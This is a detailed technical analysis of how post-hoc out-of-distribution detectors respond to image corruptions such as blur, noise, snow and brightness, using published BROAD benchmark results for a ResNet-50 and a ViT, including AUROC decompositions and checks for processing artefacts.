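An abnormal image can also have an unusually small distance. With 1,000 independent features, a typical clean image has a *D* of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a corruption halves every deviation from the class average, *D* falls to about 250, nearly 17 standard deviations below the usual value, yet the detector scores the image as exceptionally normal. Snow and brightness could do this by reducing contrast. With the ViT, the first-block distance ranks most snowy and brightened images as more normal than clean ones.

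ViM combines a feature distance with energy. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, then measures the length *r* of whatever part of an image's features lies outside them. Its ranking is equivalent to

α*r* − log Σ exp(*z*ᵢ),

where α puts *r* on a scale similar to that of the logits. Noise can raise both parts of the score if it produces unusual combinations of features and lowers the logits. Blur may shrink all the features, which raises the energy but also reduces *r*, so the two parts work against each other. That would fit the results for blur with the ResNet-50, where ViM's AUROC is 83.9% and energy's is 96.6%.

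### Why early layers can detect what the output misses

The first filters of a ResNet-50 cover 7 by 7 pixels and respond to edges, colour changes and fine texture. Gaussian noise and defocus blur both change fine texture drastically, so they should show up clearly in the early features. Increasing the brightness changes the contrast and colour of many small areas, even where the outlines remain visible.

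Later layers combine these patterns into evidence for the classes. Training favors assigning the same label to all photographs of Norfolk terriers, however grainy or bright, which can lead the network to discard such differences. If a classifier were so robust that a clean photograph and its noisy copy had identical final features, no detector could distinguish them using those features alone. Better robustness can therefore make distribution shift harder to detect from the final layer.

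Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on CIFAR-10-C. They computed the energy formula separately on the values from each layer of a small ResNet and compared the best hidden layer with the final logits:

| Corruption | AUROC, final logits | AUROC, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 84.65% | 97.26% |
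| Gaussian noise | 84.39% | 99.65% |
| Snow | 71.85% | 89.11% |
| Brightness | 56.51% | 82.98% |

The largest gain is for brightness, which is hardly detectable from the final logits. However, Guglielmo and Masana picked the best layer after seeing the results. They also let either high or low energy count as the sign of an abnormal image, because some layers give abnormal images lower energy. The right-hand column shows how much information the layers contain, but in practice nobody would know in advance which layer or direction to use. They tried to solve this by combining the energies of all layers, but the combined detectors were worse on average than the final logits at finding novel classes.

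The best layer may also depend on the corruption. Lee and colleagues found that Gaussian noise made known and novel classes harder to separate in the later layers, while defocus blur did so in the early layers. Single-layer versions of their detector sometimes beat the full version and sometimes failed badly, depending on the corruption. These results show the risk of relying on one layer, although the study did not try to detect the corruption itself.

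### BROAD's ensemble

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combine several existing scores into one. They treat the scores of an image as a short list of numbers and ask how common such a list is among clean images. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the existing scores on 45,000 held-out clean images and measure how strongly they correlate.
2. Avoid using several highly correlated scores. Where two are highly correlated, keep the one that better separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers on clean images.
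3. Discard the images that the classifier mislabels, because their scores may be unusual even though the images are clean. Going by the published accuracies, this leaves about 33,000 images for the ResNet-50 and 38,000 for the ViT.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the remaining lists of scores. This model describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and weight.
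5. For a new image, compute the list of scores *s* and use −log *p*(*s*) as the detection score, where *p*(*s*) = Σ π_k N(*s*; μ_k, Σ_k). Here π_k is the weight of cluster *k*, and N is the density of a normal distribution with centre μ_k and covariance Σ_k.

The full ensembles for both classifiers contain GradNorm, ODIN, two Mahalanobis distances (last layer and all layers) and CADet, which compares the network's features for several altered copies of an image. The ViT version adds DICE, the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit. The ResNet version adds ReAct, ViM and D_α, a confidence score based on all the probabilities. A faster version uses only the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, energy and the same two Mahalanobis distances.

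Guille-Escuret and colleagues tried mixtures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 clusters and chose ten, which worked best for finding mistakes on clean images. The choice matters little for the ResNet-50, where the average AUROC over all of BROAD's shifts ranges from 71.44% with twenty clusters to 73.51% with five.

The mixture can detect an image whose scores are all ordinary but do not normally occur together. In a simplified example with one cluster and two scores, an image is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one score and 1.5 below on the other. About 13% of clean images are at least that far from the average on any one score, so neither value is remarkable. How unusual the pair is depends on the correlation between the scores:

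| Correlation between the two scores | Share of clean images with an equally or more unusual pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 6 billion |

With a correlation of 0.9, the two scores almost always rise and fall together, so a large difference between them is strong evidence that something is wrong. Choosing weakly correlated scores avoids duplicates, but it also removes the pairs for which a disagreement would be most informative. The fast version keeps three closely related scores (maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy), which may be one reason it performs almost as well as the full versions.

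The mixture can also detect an image whose score is abnormal in the unexpected direction. An ordinary threshold would never flag an image whose Mahalanobis distance is four standard deviations below average. But if the scores were normally distributed, only about one clean image in 30,000 would score that low, so the mixture gives such an image a low likelihood and a high detection score. An exceptionally clear photograph could therefore cause a false alarm.

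This makes it questionable to leave the first-block Mahalanobis distance out of the ensemble. Guille-Escuret and colleagues exclude it because it is almost useless for finding mistakes on clean images, but a score can be bad at that and still respond strongly to corruption. With the ViT, the first-block distance separates snowy from clean images very well, though in the wrong direction, and a mixture model could have used that information. The selection favours failure detection, although BROAD's main results measure distribution shift detection.

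### Computing cost

Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured each method's running time on one graphics processor. The table gives these times as multiples of the time for one forward pass, the ordinary calculation from image to class probabilities. The times include the forward pass.

| Method | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Energy | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| ASH | 1.03 | 1.05 |
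| DICE | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| ReAct | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Mahalanobis distance, each version | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| ViM | 3.64 | 2.03 |
| GradNorm | 2.28 | 3.86 |
| ODIN | 3.22 | 2.94 |
| CADet | 5.04 | 5.15 |
| Fast ensemble | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Full ensemble, ResNet version | 10.25 | 10.92 |
| Full ensemble, ViT version | 11.53 | 13.92 |

ODIN is slow because it needs a forward pass, a backward pass to work out how to change the image, and another forward pass on the changed image. For GradNorm and ViM, more of the time probably comes from the way the code computes them. The short formula for GradNorm uses only features and probabilities that the classifier has already computed, so a better implementation should add very little time.

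With the version designed for each classifier, the full ensemble takes about eleven times as long as classification alone. That is acceptable for a benchmark of a few thousand images but would be a serious problem for a system that processes video. The fast ensemble adds only 19% to 25% to the classification time.

The table leaves out the computation some scores need beforehand. Unlike the energy score, Mahalanobis distance, ViM and DICE all need statistics from clean training images, which usually means passing many or all of the 1.28 million training images through the classifier once.

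### Choosing the settings

Choosing a detector's settings, such as ODIN's temperature or ReAct's limit, can give the detector information about the test. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) reports that the original ODIN tried 21 values of ε on a mixture of normal and abnormal images, separately for each abnormal dataset in the benchmark. Each dataset could therefore get its own value, but a real system could not do this without knowing what kind of abnormal input to expect. *Generalized ODIN* searches for ε without using abnormal images.

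BROAD fixes ODIN's parameters at ε = 0.0014 and *T* = 1,000. Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that these values came from tuning on novel classes. This tuning does not expose the detector to the test corruptions, but it may put ODIN at a disadvantage, because the best settings for unfamiliar objects may not be the best for blur. A poor result could therefore be due to the method itself or only to its settings.

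Tuning on the test corruptions would remove that disadvantage but defeat the purpose of the test. Knowing the corruption in advance can improve detection considerably. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, choosing the layer and the direction with hindsight raised the AUROC on brightness by more than 26 percentage points.

Even artificial tuning images can overlap with the test. In one set of ImageNet experiments, Mondal and colleagues followed ReAct and tuned their detector on images of pure Gaussian noise, with every pixel drawn at random. These images differ from BROAD's noisy photographs because they contain no underlying photograph. But tuning on them still gives the detector an advantage on Gaussian noise that it doesn't have on blur, snow or brightness, so comparing the four corruptions would be unfair.

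In another experiment, the same researchers separated tuning from testing more fully. They compared 21 detectors on ImageNet-C and other datasets with covariate shifts, using settings that they had chosen earlier for novel classes and without corrupted images. They had tuned their own detector on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 1,763 photographs from OpenImage-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects.

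Publishing results for several reasonable settings instead of one would also help. For ReAct, these could be limits at the 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the clean features. If ReAct beats plain energy on snow at only one of the three, the advantage probably depends more on the setting than on the method.

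## Reading the results for each corruption

For distribution shift detection with the ResNet-50, no existing detector in BROAD has an AUROC above 77% on brightness, although almost all exceed 94% on Gaussian noise. The two tables below give the AUROCs, in per cent, that Guille-Escuret and colleagues published for a selection of detectors. In each cell, the first number is for distribution shift detection and the second is for error detection.

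**ResNet-50**

| | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classifier's accuracy* | *15.0* | *5.7* | *15.6* | *55.6* |
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.1 / 98.3 | 94.9 / 98.0 | 87.6 / 94.7 | 70.3 / 92.8 |
| Energy | 96.6 / 98.8 | 97.9 / 99.1 | 94.3 / 97.7 | 75.8 / 90.9 |
| GradNorm | 98.0 / 98.9 | 97.0 / 97.8 | 90.1 / 93.0 | 72.5 / 81.2 |
| ViM | 83.9 / 89.9 | 97.1 / 98.5 | 94.2 / 97.1 | 72.8 / 86.6 |
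| Mahalanobis, first block | 46.4 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 98.4 | 88.7 / 88.9 | 72.7 / 72.4 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 68.9 / 68.7 | 96.4 / 96.4 | 78.7 / 79.2 | 57.0 / 59.1 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 92.9 / 93.1 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 91.3 / 91.7 | 74.0 / 75.2 |
| Fast ensemble | 98.1 / 99.3 | 99.4 / 99.7 | 95.0 / 97.7 | 73.8 / 89.3 |

**Vision Transformer**

| | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
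|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classifier's accuracy* | *42.1* | *42.9* | *56.8* | *76.1* |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.8 / 98.3 | 85.7 / 97.3 | 77.1 / 95.5 | 62.8 / 92.0 |
| Energy | 94.5 / 98.9 | 91.2 / 97.8 | 83.5 / 95.5 | 66.1 / 87.8 |
| GradNorm | 99.0 / 99.8 | 88.3 / 96.5 | 83.2 / 94.3 | 69.5 / 85.4 |
| ViM | 82.0 / 90.6 | 91.9 / 97.8 | 81.5 / 93.6 | 63.8 / 84.6 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 41.0 / 40.3 | 62.5 / 61.6 | 7.0 / 6.8 | 15.4 / 14.1 |
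| Mahalanobis, last layer | 82.3 / 91.2 | 97.2 / 99.5 | 85.1 / 95.3 | 68.6 / 99.6 (?) |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.7 / 99.8 | 99.99 / 99.99 | 96.1 / 96.9 | 86.3 / 99.7 (?) |
| Fast ensemble | 99.3 / 99.97 | 99.97 / 100 | 90.9 / 98.8 | 76.1 / 94.9 |

The two figures with question marks are probably errors. For the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, the two scoring rules differ by less than one point on blur, noise and snow, but by 13 points on brightness. The same score is nearly useless for finding the ViT's mistakes on clean images, where its AUROC is 54.9%, so a near-perfect result on brightened images would be strange. BROAD's published averages include both figures, so any error occurred before the averaging.

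The ViT's accuracies also make the size of the test sets uncertain. With 5,000 images per corruption, every accuracy must be a multiple of 0.02%. The ResNet-50's accuracies fit this, but the ViT's exact accuracies on blur and noise are 42.09% and 42.85%. Either the ViT's test sets were larger or these two figures are wrong as well.

### What the average leaves out

BROAD's main results table gives only the average over the four corruptions. For energy with the ResNet-50, that average is 91.1%, but the result is only 75.8% for brightness and above 94% for each of the other three.

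The gap between noise and brightness is larger in the share of images flagged than in AUROC. Suppose the scores of clean and corrupted images follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of clean images. An AUROC of 91.1% then corresponds to flagging about 60% of corrupted images. Under the same assumptions, Energy's results correspond to flagging 89% of the noisy images and only 26% of the brightened ones.

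Two detectors with the same average can have different weaknesses. With the ViT, ODIN and CADet both average 79.7%, but ODIN reaches 94.0% on noise and 87.2% on blur, while CADet reaches 72.5% on noise and 98.1% on blur. ODIN is therefore the better choice for grainy pictures and CADet for unfocused ones, which the average doesn't show.

### Confidence follows accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance need not

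For both classifiers, the maximum softmax probability detects a corruption better the more the corruption lowers accuracy. With the ViT, its AUROC falls from 88.8% on blur to 85.7% on noise, 77.1% on snow and 62.8% on brightness, while accuracy rises in the same order. With the ResNet-50, AUROC is highest on noise and second highest on blur, and accuracy again rises as AUROC falls. Four corruptions are a small sample, but one would expect this pattern from a score that measures the classifier's confidence.

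The all-layer Mahalanobis distance behaves differently with the ViT. It reaches 99.99% on Gaussian noise, although the ViT classifies 42.9% of the noisy images correctly. On brightness it reaches 86.3%, 23 points higher than softmax, although the ViT still classifies more than three quarters of these images correctly.

It is clearly the better of the two at detecting corruption. Whether it would make a good alarm depends on how often it flags images that the classifier gets right, and the published figures are enough to work this out.

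### Separating correct answers from mistakes

Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy on the corrupted images. A randomly chosen corrupted image is correctly classified with probability *a* and misclassified with probability 1 − *a*. The chance that it scores as more abnormal than a random clean image is therefore a weighted average:

AUROC = *a* × AUROC_correct + (1 − *a*) × AUROC_wrong.

AUROC_correct compares only the correctly classified corrupted images with the clean ones, and AUROC_wrong does the same for the misclassified ones. The identity is exact if all three comparisons use the same clean images.

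AUROC_wrong cannot exceed 100%, which gives a lower limit for the other term:

AUROC_correct ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/*a*.

For the all-layer Mahalanobis distance on noise, *a* is 0.4285 and the AUROC is 0.9999, which means it was at least 0.99985 before rounding. AUROC_correct is therefore at least 1 − 0.00015/0.4285, or 99.96%. By this distance, nearly every noisy image that the ViT classifies correctly is more abnormal than nearly every clean image.

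This also limits how many correctly classified noisy images an alarm could leave unflagged. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, any unflagged noisy image scores below at least that 5%. If all the correctly classified noisy images went unflagged, AUROC_correct would therefore be at least 5 points below 100. It is only 0.04 points below, so fewer than 1% of them can go unflagged. Out of 1,000 noisy images, the ViT classifies roughly 428 correctly, and the alarm would flag at least 424 of those.

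That is the desired behaviour under distribution shift detection, but for someone who only wants to hear about mistakes, it is a serious fault.

### How softmax treats brightened images

For the maximum softmax probability on brightness with the ResNet-50, the results under BROAD's two scoring rules are far apart: 70.3% for distribution shift detection and 92.8% for error detection. The identity can explain the difference, but it takes one more step. Error detection compares the misclassified brightened images only with *correctly classified* clean images, whereas AUROC_wrong compares them with all clean images. Since the ResNet-50 gets 74.2% of the clean images right,

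AUROC_wrong = 0.742 × 0.928 + 0.258 × *u*,

where *u* is the chance that a misclassified brightened image scores as more abnormal than a misclassified clean one. Nobody has published *u*. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, AUROC_wrong lies between 68.8% and 94.6%, and AUROC_correct between 50.9% and 71.5%.

Two plausible assumptions narrow AUROC_correct to between 52.4% and 61.2%. The first is that *u* is at least 50%, meaning that brightening does not make the classifier more confident in its mistakes. The second is that *u* is at most 92.8%, because misclassified clean images should be harder to distinguish from brightened images than correctly classified ones are. These limits also assume that both tests used the same clean images and that the published accuracies apply to the images tested.

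Even 50% is not quite the right baseline, because correctly classified images are less abnormal than average to begin with. On clean images alone, softmax ranks a mistake as more abnormal than a correct answer 86.3% of the time. From this and the clean accuracy, one can calculate how each group compares with a random clean image:

| Group of images (ResNet-50) | Chance of scoring as more abnormal than a random clean image |
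|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | 40.6% |
| Brightened, correctly classified | 52% to 61% |
| Clean, misclassified | 76.9% |
| Brightened, misclassified | 82% to 93% |

Brightening therefore raises the scores of correctly classified images somewhat, but most still score as more normal than a clean photograph that the classifier gets wrong, which is roughly how a failure detector should rank them.

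Part of the 70.3% AUROC comes from the larger number of mistakes. If brightening had turned some correct answers into mistakes but left the scores within the correct and incorrect groups as they are for clean images, the AUROC would have been 0.556 × 40.6% + 0.444 × 76.9%, or 56.7%. The remaining 14 or so points come from lower confidence within the two groups.

The same calculation for the ViT, with *u* allowed to take any value, separates the two detectors clearly:

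| Corruption | AUROC_correct, softmax | AUROC_correct, all-layer Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 75% to 96% | at least 99.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 70% to 89% | at least 99.9% |
| Snow | 63% to 74% | at least 93% |
| Brightness | 53% to 58% | at least 82% |

Softmax flags some corrupted images that the ViT classifies correctly, particularly blurred ones. But the Mahalanobis distance would flag many more correctly classified images for every corruption in the table.

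These results don't show how well either detector ranks mistakes above correct answers within a corrupted set. On noise, both mistakes and correct answers have larger Mahalanobis distances than nearly all clean images, but comparing them with clean images can't show which of the two groups has the larger distances.

### Evidence from the middle layers

Later studies support the idea that a ViT's middle layers contain information about corruption that its output mostly lacks. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of a ViT. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's values as a combination of learned features, only a few of which can be active at once. Their detector compares an image's active features with the average for the predicted class and averages the similarity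 over the layers.

In two-dimensional plots of these features, the ImageNet-C images were separate from the clean ones in layers 4 and 7, and formed clusters by type of corruption. In the final layer, the two sets largely overlapped. Such plots can distort distances, but the AUROC for each layer showed the same pattern. ImageNet-C was easier to detect in earlier layers, whereas ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renditions, was easiest to detect in the last one.

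Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) measured how far the average features of ImageNet-C lie from those of clean images at each severity in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. In the ViT's last layer, the cosine distance rises steadily from 0.215 at severity 1 to 0.383 at severity 5. In the sixth of its twelve blocks, the distance is 0.071 at severity 1 and 0.074 at severity 5, with a slight dip in between.

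A detector that uses the middle layers may therefore respond to mild corruption almost as strongly as to severe corruption, while one that uses the output responds only when the corruption is severe. However, distances between averages do not show how well individual images separate. The middle layers could also be reacting to something the files share at every severity, such as JPEG compression.

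Using more layers does not help every method. Karmacharya and colleagues found that it improved their own detector and KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, but sometimes worsened a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. In BROAD, too, the all-layer distance is outstanding only with the ViT; with the ResNet-50, energy beats it on every corruption except noise.

### Scores in the wrong direction

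The lowest AUROC for distribution shift detection in the tables is 7.0%, for the first-block Mahalanobis distance on snow with the ViT. This distance separates snowy images from clean ones very well, but it ranks the snowy images as more normal, probably because they have lower contrast. With the sign reversed, the AUROC would be 93.0% on snow and 84.6% on brightness.

But nobody could have chosen that sign from clean images alone, and it would be wrong for noise, where the AUROC would drop from 62.5% to 37.5%. It would also be wrong for the ResNet-50, where the same distance works in the expected direction for noise, snow and brightness. The logit norm, which measures the size of the logits, has a similar problem. Its AUROC averages 82.8% on the four corruptions with the ResNet-50 and 40.0% with the ViT.

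Generative models, which learn to imitate their training data, can fail in the same way. Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) note in *DisCoPatch* that these models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. One remedy they describe is to flag images whose likelihood is above or below the typical range.

The same remedy would work for the first-block distance, and its thresholds require only clean images. Under the bell-curve assumption, with false alarms on 5% of clean images, the three possible rules would catch the following shares of snowy images:

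| Rule | Snowy images flagged |
|---|---|
| Flag unusually large distances | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Flag unusually small distances | 67% |
| Flag both | 55% |

A two-sided rule, which flags both unusually high and unusually low scores, does 12 points worse than a one-sided rule in the right direction. This is a modest difference, given that the two-sided rule doesn't require knowing the direction. It can also help when the AUROC is close to 50%. If a corruption makes half of the scores unusually high and the other half unusually low, the AUROC may be exactly 50% even though every image is easy to recognise as corrupted.

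Reversed scores also occur with other covariate shifts. Mondal and colleagues tested 21 detectors on pictures from the image generator BigGAN, and 15 had an AUROC below 50%. The generated pictures seem to be unusually typical examples of their classes, which may explain the reversal. BROAD's ResNet-50 classifies 88.6% of the BigGAN pictures correctly, compared with 74.2% of real photographs.

### What the ensembles gain and lose

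BROAD's ensembles improve the detection of corruptions very little. With the ResNet-50, the fast ensemble averages 91.6% over the four corruptions, and DICE, the best single detector, averages 91.4%. The ensemble is slightly better than DICE on blur, noise and snow but 2.3 points worse on brightness, where Energy, one of the ensemble's components, also does better than the ensemble.

With the ViT, the best ensemble performs worse than the all-layer Mahalanobis distance alone, even though it includes that distance. The ensemble averages 92.8% against 95.6%, and scores four points lower on snow and seven lower on brightness. Its other scores evidently dilute the Mahalanobis distance.

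The ensemble's benefit comes from other parts of the benchmark. On photographs with multiple labels, the same Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 26.1%, while the ensemble reaches 73.3%. Over all five kinds of shift, the ensemble designed for the ViT averages 84.4%, 6.9 points more than the best single detector.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues report a gain of 4.0 points for the ResNet-50, but their table supports a gain of only 1.9. They compare their ensemble, at 73.9%, with ReAct, at 69.8%, although SHE, which compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class, averages 71.9% in the same table.

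Under error detection, the ensembles do better on brightness, the hardest corruption, at least for the ViT. The fast ensemble reaches 94.9%, compared with 92.1% for D_α, the best existing detector if the two doubtful Mahalanobis figures are excluded. With the ResNet-50, D_α reaches 93.0% and the fast ensemble 89.3%.

### Do detecting shift and detecting errors go together?

To test the claim by Guille-Escuret and colleagues that detectors rank similarly under both scoring rules, one can rank the seventeen existing detectors under each rule and calculate the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Their published figures give:

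| Classifier and corruption | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 5.7% | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50, defocus blur | 15.0% | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, snow | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| ViT, defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.86 |
| ViT, Gaussian noise | 42.9% | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 55.6% | 0.41 |
| ViT, snow | 56.8% | 0.53 |
| ViT, brightness | 76.1% | 0.31 |

The claim holds wherever the classifier gets fewer than half of the corrupted images right, and it fails in the other three cases. We would expect this from the identity. When the classifier gets nearly all corrupted images wrong, the two rules test nearly the same images, so their results can hardly differ. If it still gets most of them right, distribution shift detection depends mainly on images that error detection leaves out.

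For the ViT on brightness, some methods rank very differently at detecting the shift and at detecting errors. DICE ranks second at detecting the shift and thirteenth at detecting errors, CADet third and fifteenth, and D_α thirteenth and third. The correlation falls from 0.31 to 0.11 without the two Mahalanobis scores whose error detection figures look wrong.

The ViT's D_α score on noise, 96.29%, also looks suspicious. It is more than ten points above softmax, whereas the two scores are within 0.6 points of each other on blur, snow and brightness. If it is a misprint for 86.29%, the correlation on noise rises to 0.95, but the conclusion doesn't change.

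Developers may not need to choose between detecting shift and finding mistakes when the noise or blur is severe, but they do for brightness. A developer who picks the best shift detector for the ViT's brightened images has little reason to expect that it will also be good at finding mistakes.

### Later measurements on covariate shifts

Two 2026 studies tested many of the same detectors on ImageNet-C as a whole. Mondal and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and the detector settings they had chosen for novel classes. Gabetni and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 and, for most detectors, the implementations in OpenOOD. The next table compares their AUROCs with BROAD's averages over four corruptions at severity 5.

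| Detector | ResNet-50, BROAD | ResNet-50, Mondal and colleagues | ViT, BROAD | ViT, Gabetni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 74.7% |
| Energy | 91.1% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 73.7% |
| ReAct | 89.8% | 82.3% | 83.7% | 75.8% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.8% | 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 75.2% | 69.1% | 83.3% | 75.1% |
| KNN | not tested | 85.0% | not tested | 75.0% |

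Every later figure is lower than BROAD's. This fits the expectation that corruptions are easiest to detect at severity 5, because the later figures cover all of ImageNet-C, including the milder levels. But ImageNet-C also includes eleven other corruptions, and the classifiers may have been trained differently, so the size of the drop does not measure the effect of severity alone.

The detectors' ranking also changes. With the ResNet-50, energy is four points ahead of ViM in BROAD and two points behind it in the later test. In BROAD, ViM is weak on defocus blur, which makes up a quarter of BROAD's average but only a fifteenth of the full set of corruptions.

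In the tests by Mondal and colleagues, Gram is the best detector on ImageNet-C, at 88.0%. Gram checks for unusual correlations between features at several depths of the network. It ranks only eighteenth on novel classes, so a ranking based on novel classes would have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for corruptions. Their own detector, PLF, reaches 84.7% on ImageNet-C and comes second on average over eight sets of covariate-shifted images.

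Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax, ranks first on that average. It reaches 86.3% on ImageNet-C, almost eight points more than plain softmax. This gap is hard to explain, because such a mild adjustment usually changes the ranking of images only a little. In the tests by Gabetni and colleagues, the two methods differ by half a point.

Gabetni and colleagues' 50.1% AUROC for ASH on ImageNet-C with the ViT also needs checking, because it may well be a mistake. They report 73.7% for energy on the same dataset, but identical AUROCs for the two methods on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected photographs. In BROAD, the two methods are equal on all four corruptions with the ViT.

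Results on other covariate shifts depend heavily on how much the images differ from the training data. GenImage, in the last column, contains AI-generated images of ImageNet classes.

| Detector | ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2, ViT | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, ViT | GenImage, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.5% | 57.5% | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.2% |
| Energy | 58.6% | 54.3% | 87.0% | 72.5% | 53.2% |
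| ViM | 57.3% | 57.9% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 56.0% |
| KNN | 56.4% | 58.3% | 87.6% | 86.0% | 59.5% |

All four detectors are close to chance on ImageNet-V2. This is reasonable, because the dataset was an attempt to repeat the way ImageNet was collected. The GenImage results are more troubling for anyone hoping to recognise generated pictures with a post-hoc detector.

Anomaly detectors, which model the features of normal images without using class probabilities, can do better on corruptions than post-hoc detectors. Of those Gabetni and colleagues tested, PaDiM does best on ImageNet-C. It reaches 85.6% with the ViT's features, six points more than the best of the fourteen post-hoc detectors, but performs at chance on ImageNet-V2.

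DisCoPatch uses a network trained to distinguish real image patches from the output of a generative model, and it needs no classifier. Some of that output is too smooth, like a blurred image, and some has too much fine detail, like a noisy one. Caetano and colleagues, who developed DisCoPatch, report an AUROC of 97.2% on ImageNet-C, against 84.7% for ASH with a ResNet-50. Gabetni and colleagues measured only 77.7% for DisCoPatch, so its advantage may depend on how the images are prepared or selected.

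The highest figures come from detectors that are given examples of the corruption in advance. Gabetni and colleagues' method, S-PUNA, uses a set of clean photographs and an unlabelled mixture of clean and shifted ones. It finds likely shifted images in the mixture, starting with those farthest from the clean set, and uses them to train a small network. With ResNet-50 features, it reaches an AUROC of 99.3% on ImageNet-C. When the mixture contained a different shift, such as drawings or generated pictures, the AUROC on ImageNet-C was 68% to 73%, no better than that of an ordinary post-hoc detector.

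When corrupted photographs of known classes count as normal, detectors that are sensitive to corruption perform worse. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-based detectors under this full-spectrum rule. Their AUROC was more than 20% lower when the known classes came from ImageNet-C than when they came from clean ImageNet, a larger drop than for ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-R.

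## Checking that a high score means what it seems to mean

With the ViT, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance separates noisy photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.99%. The noise is probably the main reason, but the released ImageNet-C pictures have also been cropped and JPEG-compressed again, and a detector could react to either of those changes.

### Traces of cropping and compression

Standard loading code shrinks an ImageNet validation photograph, typically about 500 pixels wide, until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224. Released ImageNet-C files are already 224 by 224 pixels. If the same code loads them, it enlarges them to 256 by 256 before cropping. The classifier then receives only the central 77% of each file's area, magnified by 14%, so the corrupted photographs differ from the originals in zoom as well as in corruption.

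A subtler trace comes from JPEG compression, which works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them. Shrinking a clean photograph softens these edges, but an ImageNet-C file has new ones at full size. Guille-Escuret and colleagues do not say how they loaded the files, so either trace could have influenced their results.

The check is to send clean photographs through every step except the corruption:

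1. Crop the clean photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and save them with the JPEG settings of the corrupted files.
2. Load them with the same code as the corrupted files and compute the detection scores.
3. Compute the AUROC between these processed photographs and the untouched ones. It should be near 50%. With 5,000 photographs in each set, chance alone would rarely push it outside 48.9% to 51.1%.

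Suppose this control gives an AUROC of 58%, and the brightened photographs get 75% against the untouched ones. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the two effects add up, brightness alone accounts for an AUROC of about 68%. In practice, the processed photographs can replace the untouched ones as the clean set, which makes this calculation unnecessary.

There is good evidence that image networks retain traces of how a picture was processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They processed ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings, then trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the features. With encoders trained on pictures and text, such as CLIP, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening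 and resizing. Guessing would give 17% for compression, which had six settings, and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

The traces also affected which images were close together in feature space. This is a concern for detectors that measure distances in that space, but Ramos and colleagues did not test any. A classifier trained to recognize compression can succeed even when compression hardly changes a detector's score.

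To find the cause, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026) recompressed the ImageNet-1K training photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and varied how closely the setting depended on the class. When the setting did not depend on the class, the trained ResNet-50's features revealed almost nothing about it. The features of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs revealed more. Ordinary ImageNet-1K evidently contains a weak link between compression and class, which the network learns to use.

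The link is stronger in ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and networks pretrained on it were more sensitive. BROAD's ViT may be one of these networks, since its accuracy of 85.3% is close to the 85.5% that Li and colleagues list for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

Sensitivity to processing is also hard to remove without affecting the test. Stojnić and colleagues reduced it most by adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion to training. A network trained that way would already have seen blur, so its AUROC on defocus blur would no longer measure how well it detects an unfamiliar corruption.

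### Traces of the corruption program

The corruption program can leave a cue that real photographs lack. At severity 5, the brightness program adds half of the full range to each pixel's value (its largest colour number), so no pixel can have a value below about 127, apart from small compression errors. Nearly every ordinary photograph has something darker in it, such as a pupil, a tyre or a shadow under a chair.

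Because the brightness corruption adds a constant to the image, a rule that uses only the darkest 1% of pixels should separate brightened photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, without any network. BROAD's best existing detector reaches 76.2% with the ResNet-50. But the rule would often fail on real overexposure, because more light multiplies the brightness of a scene and so leaves black areas nearly black.

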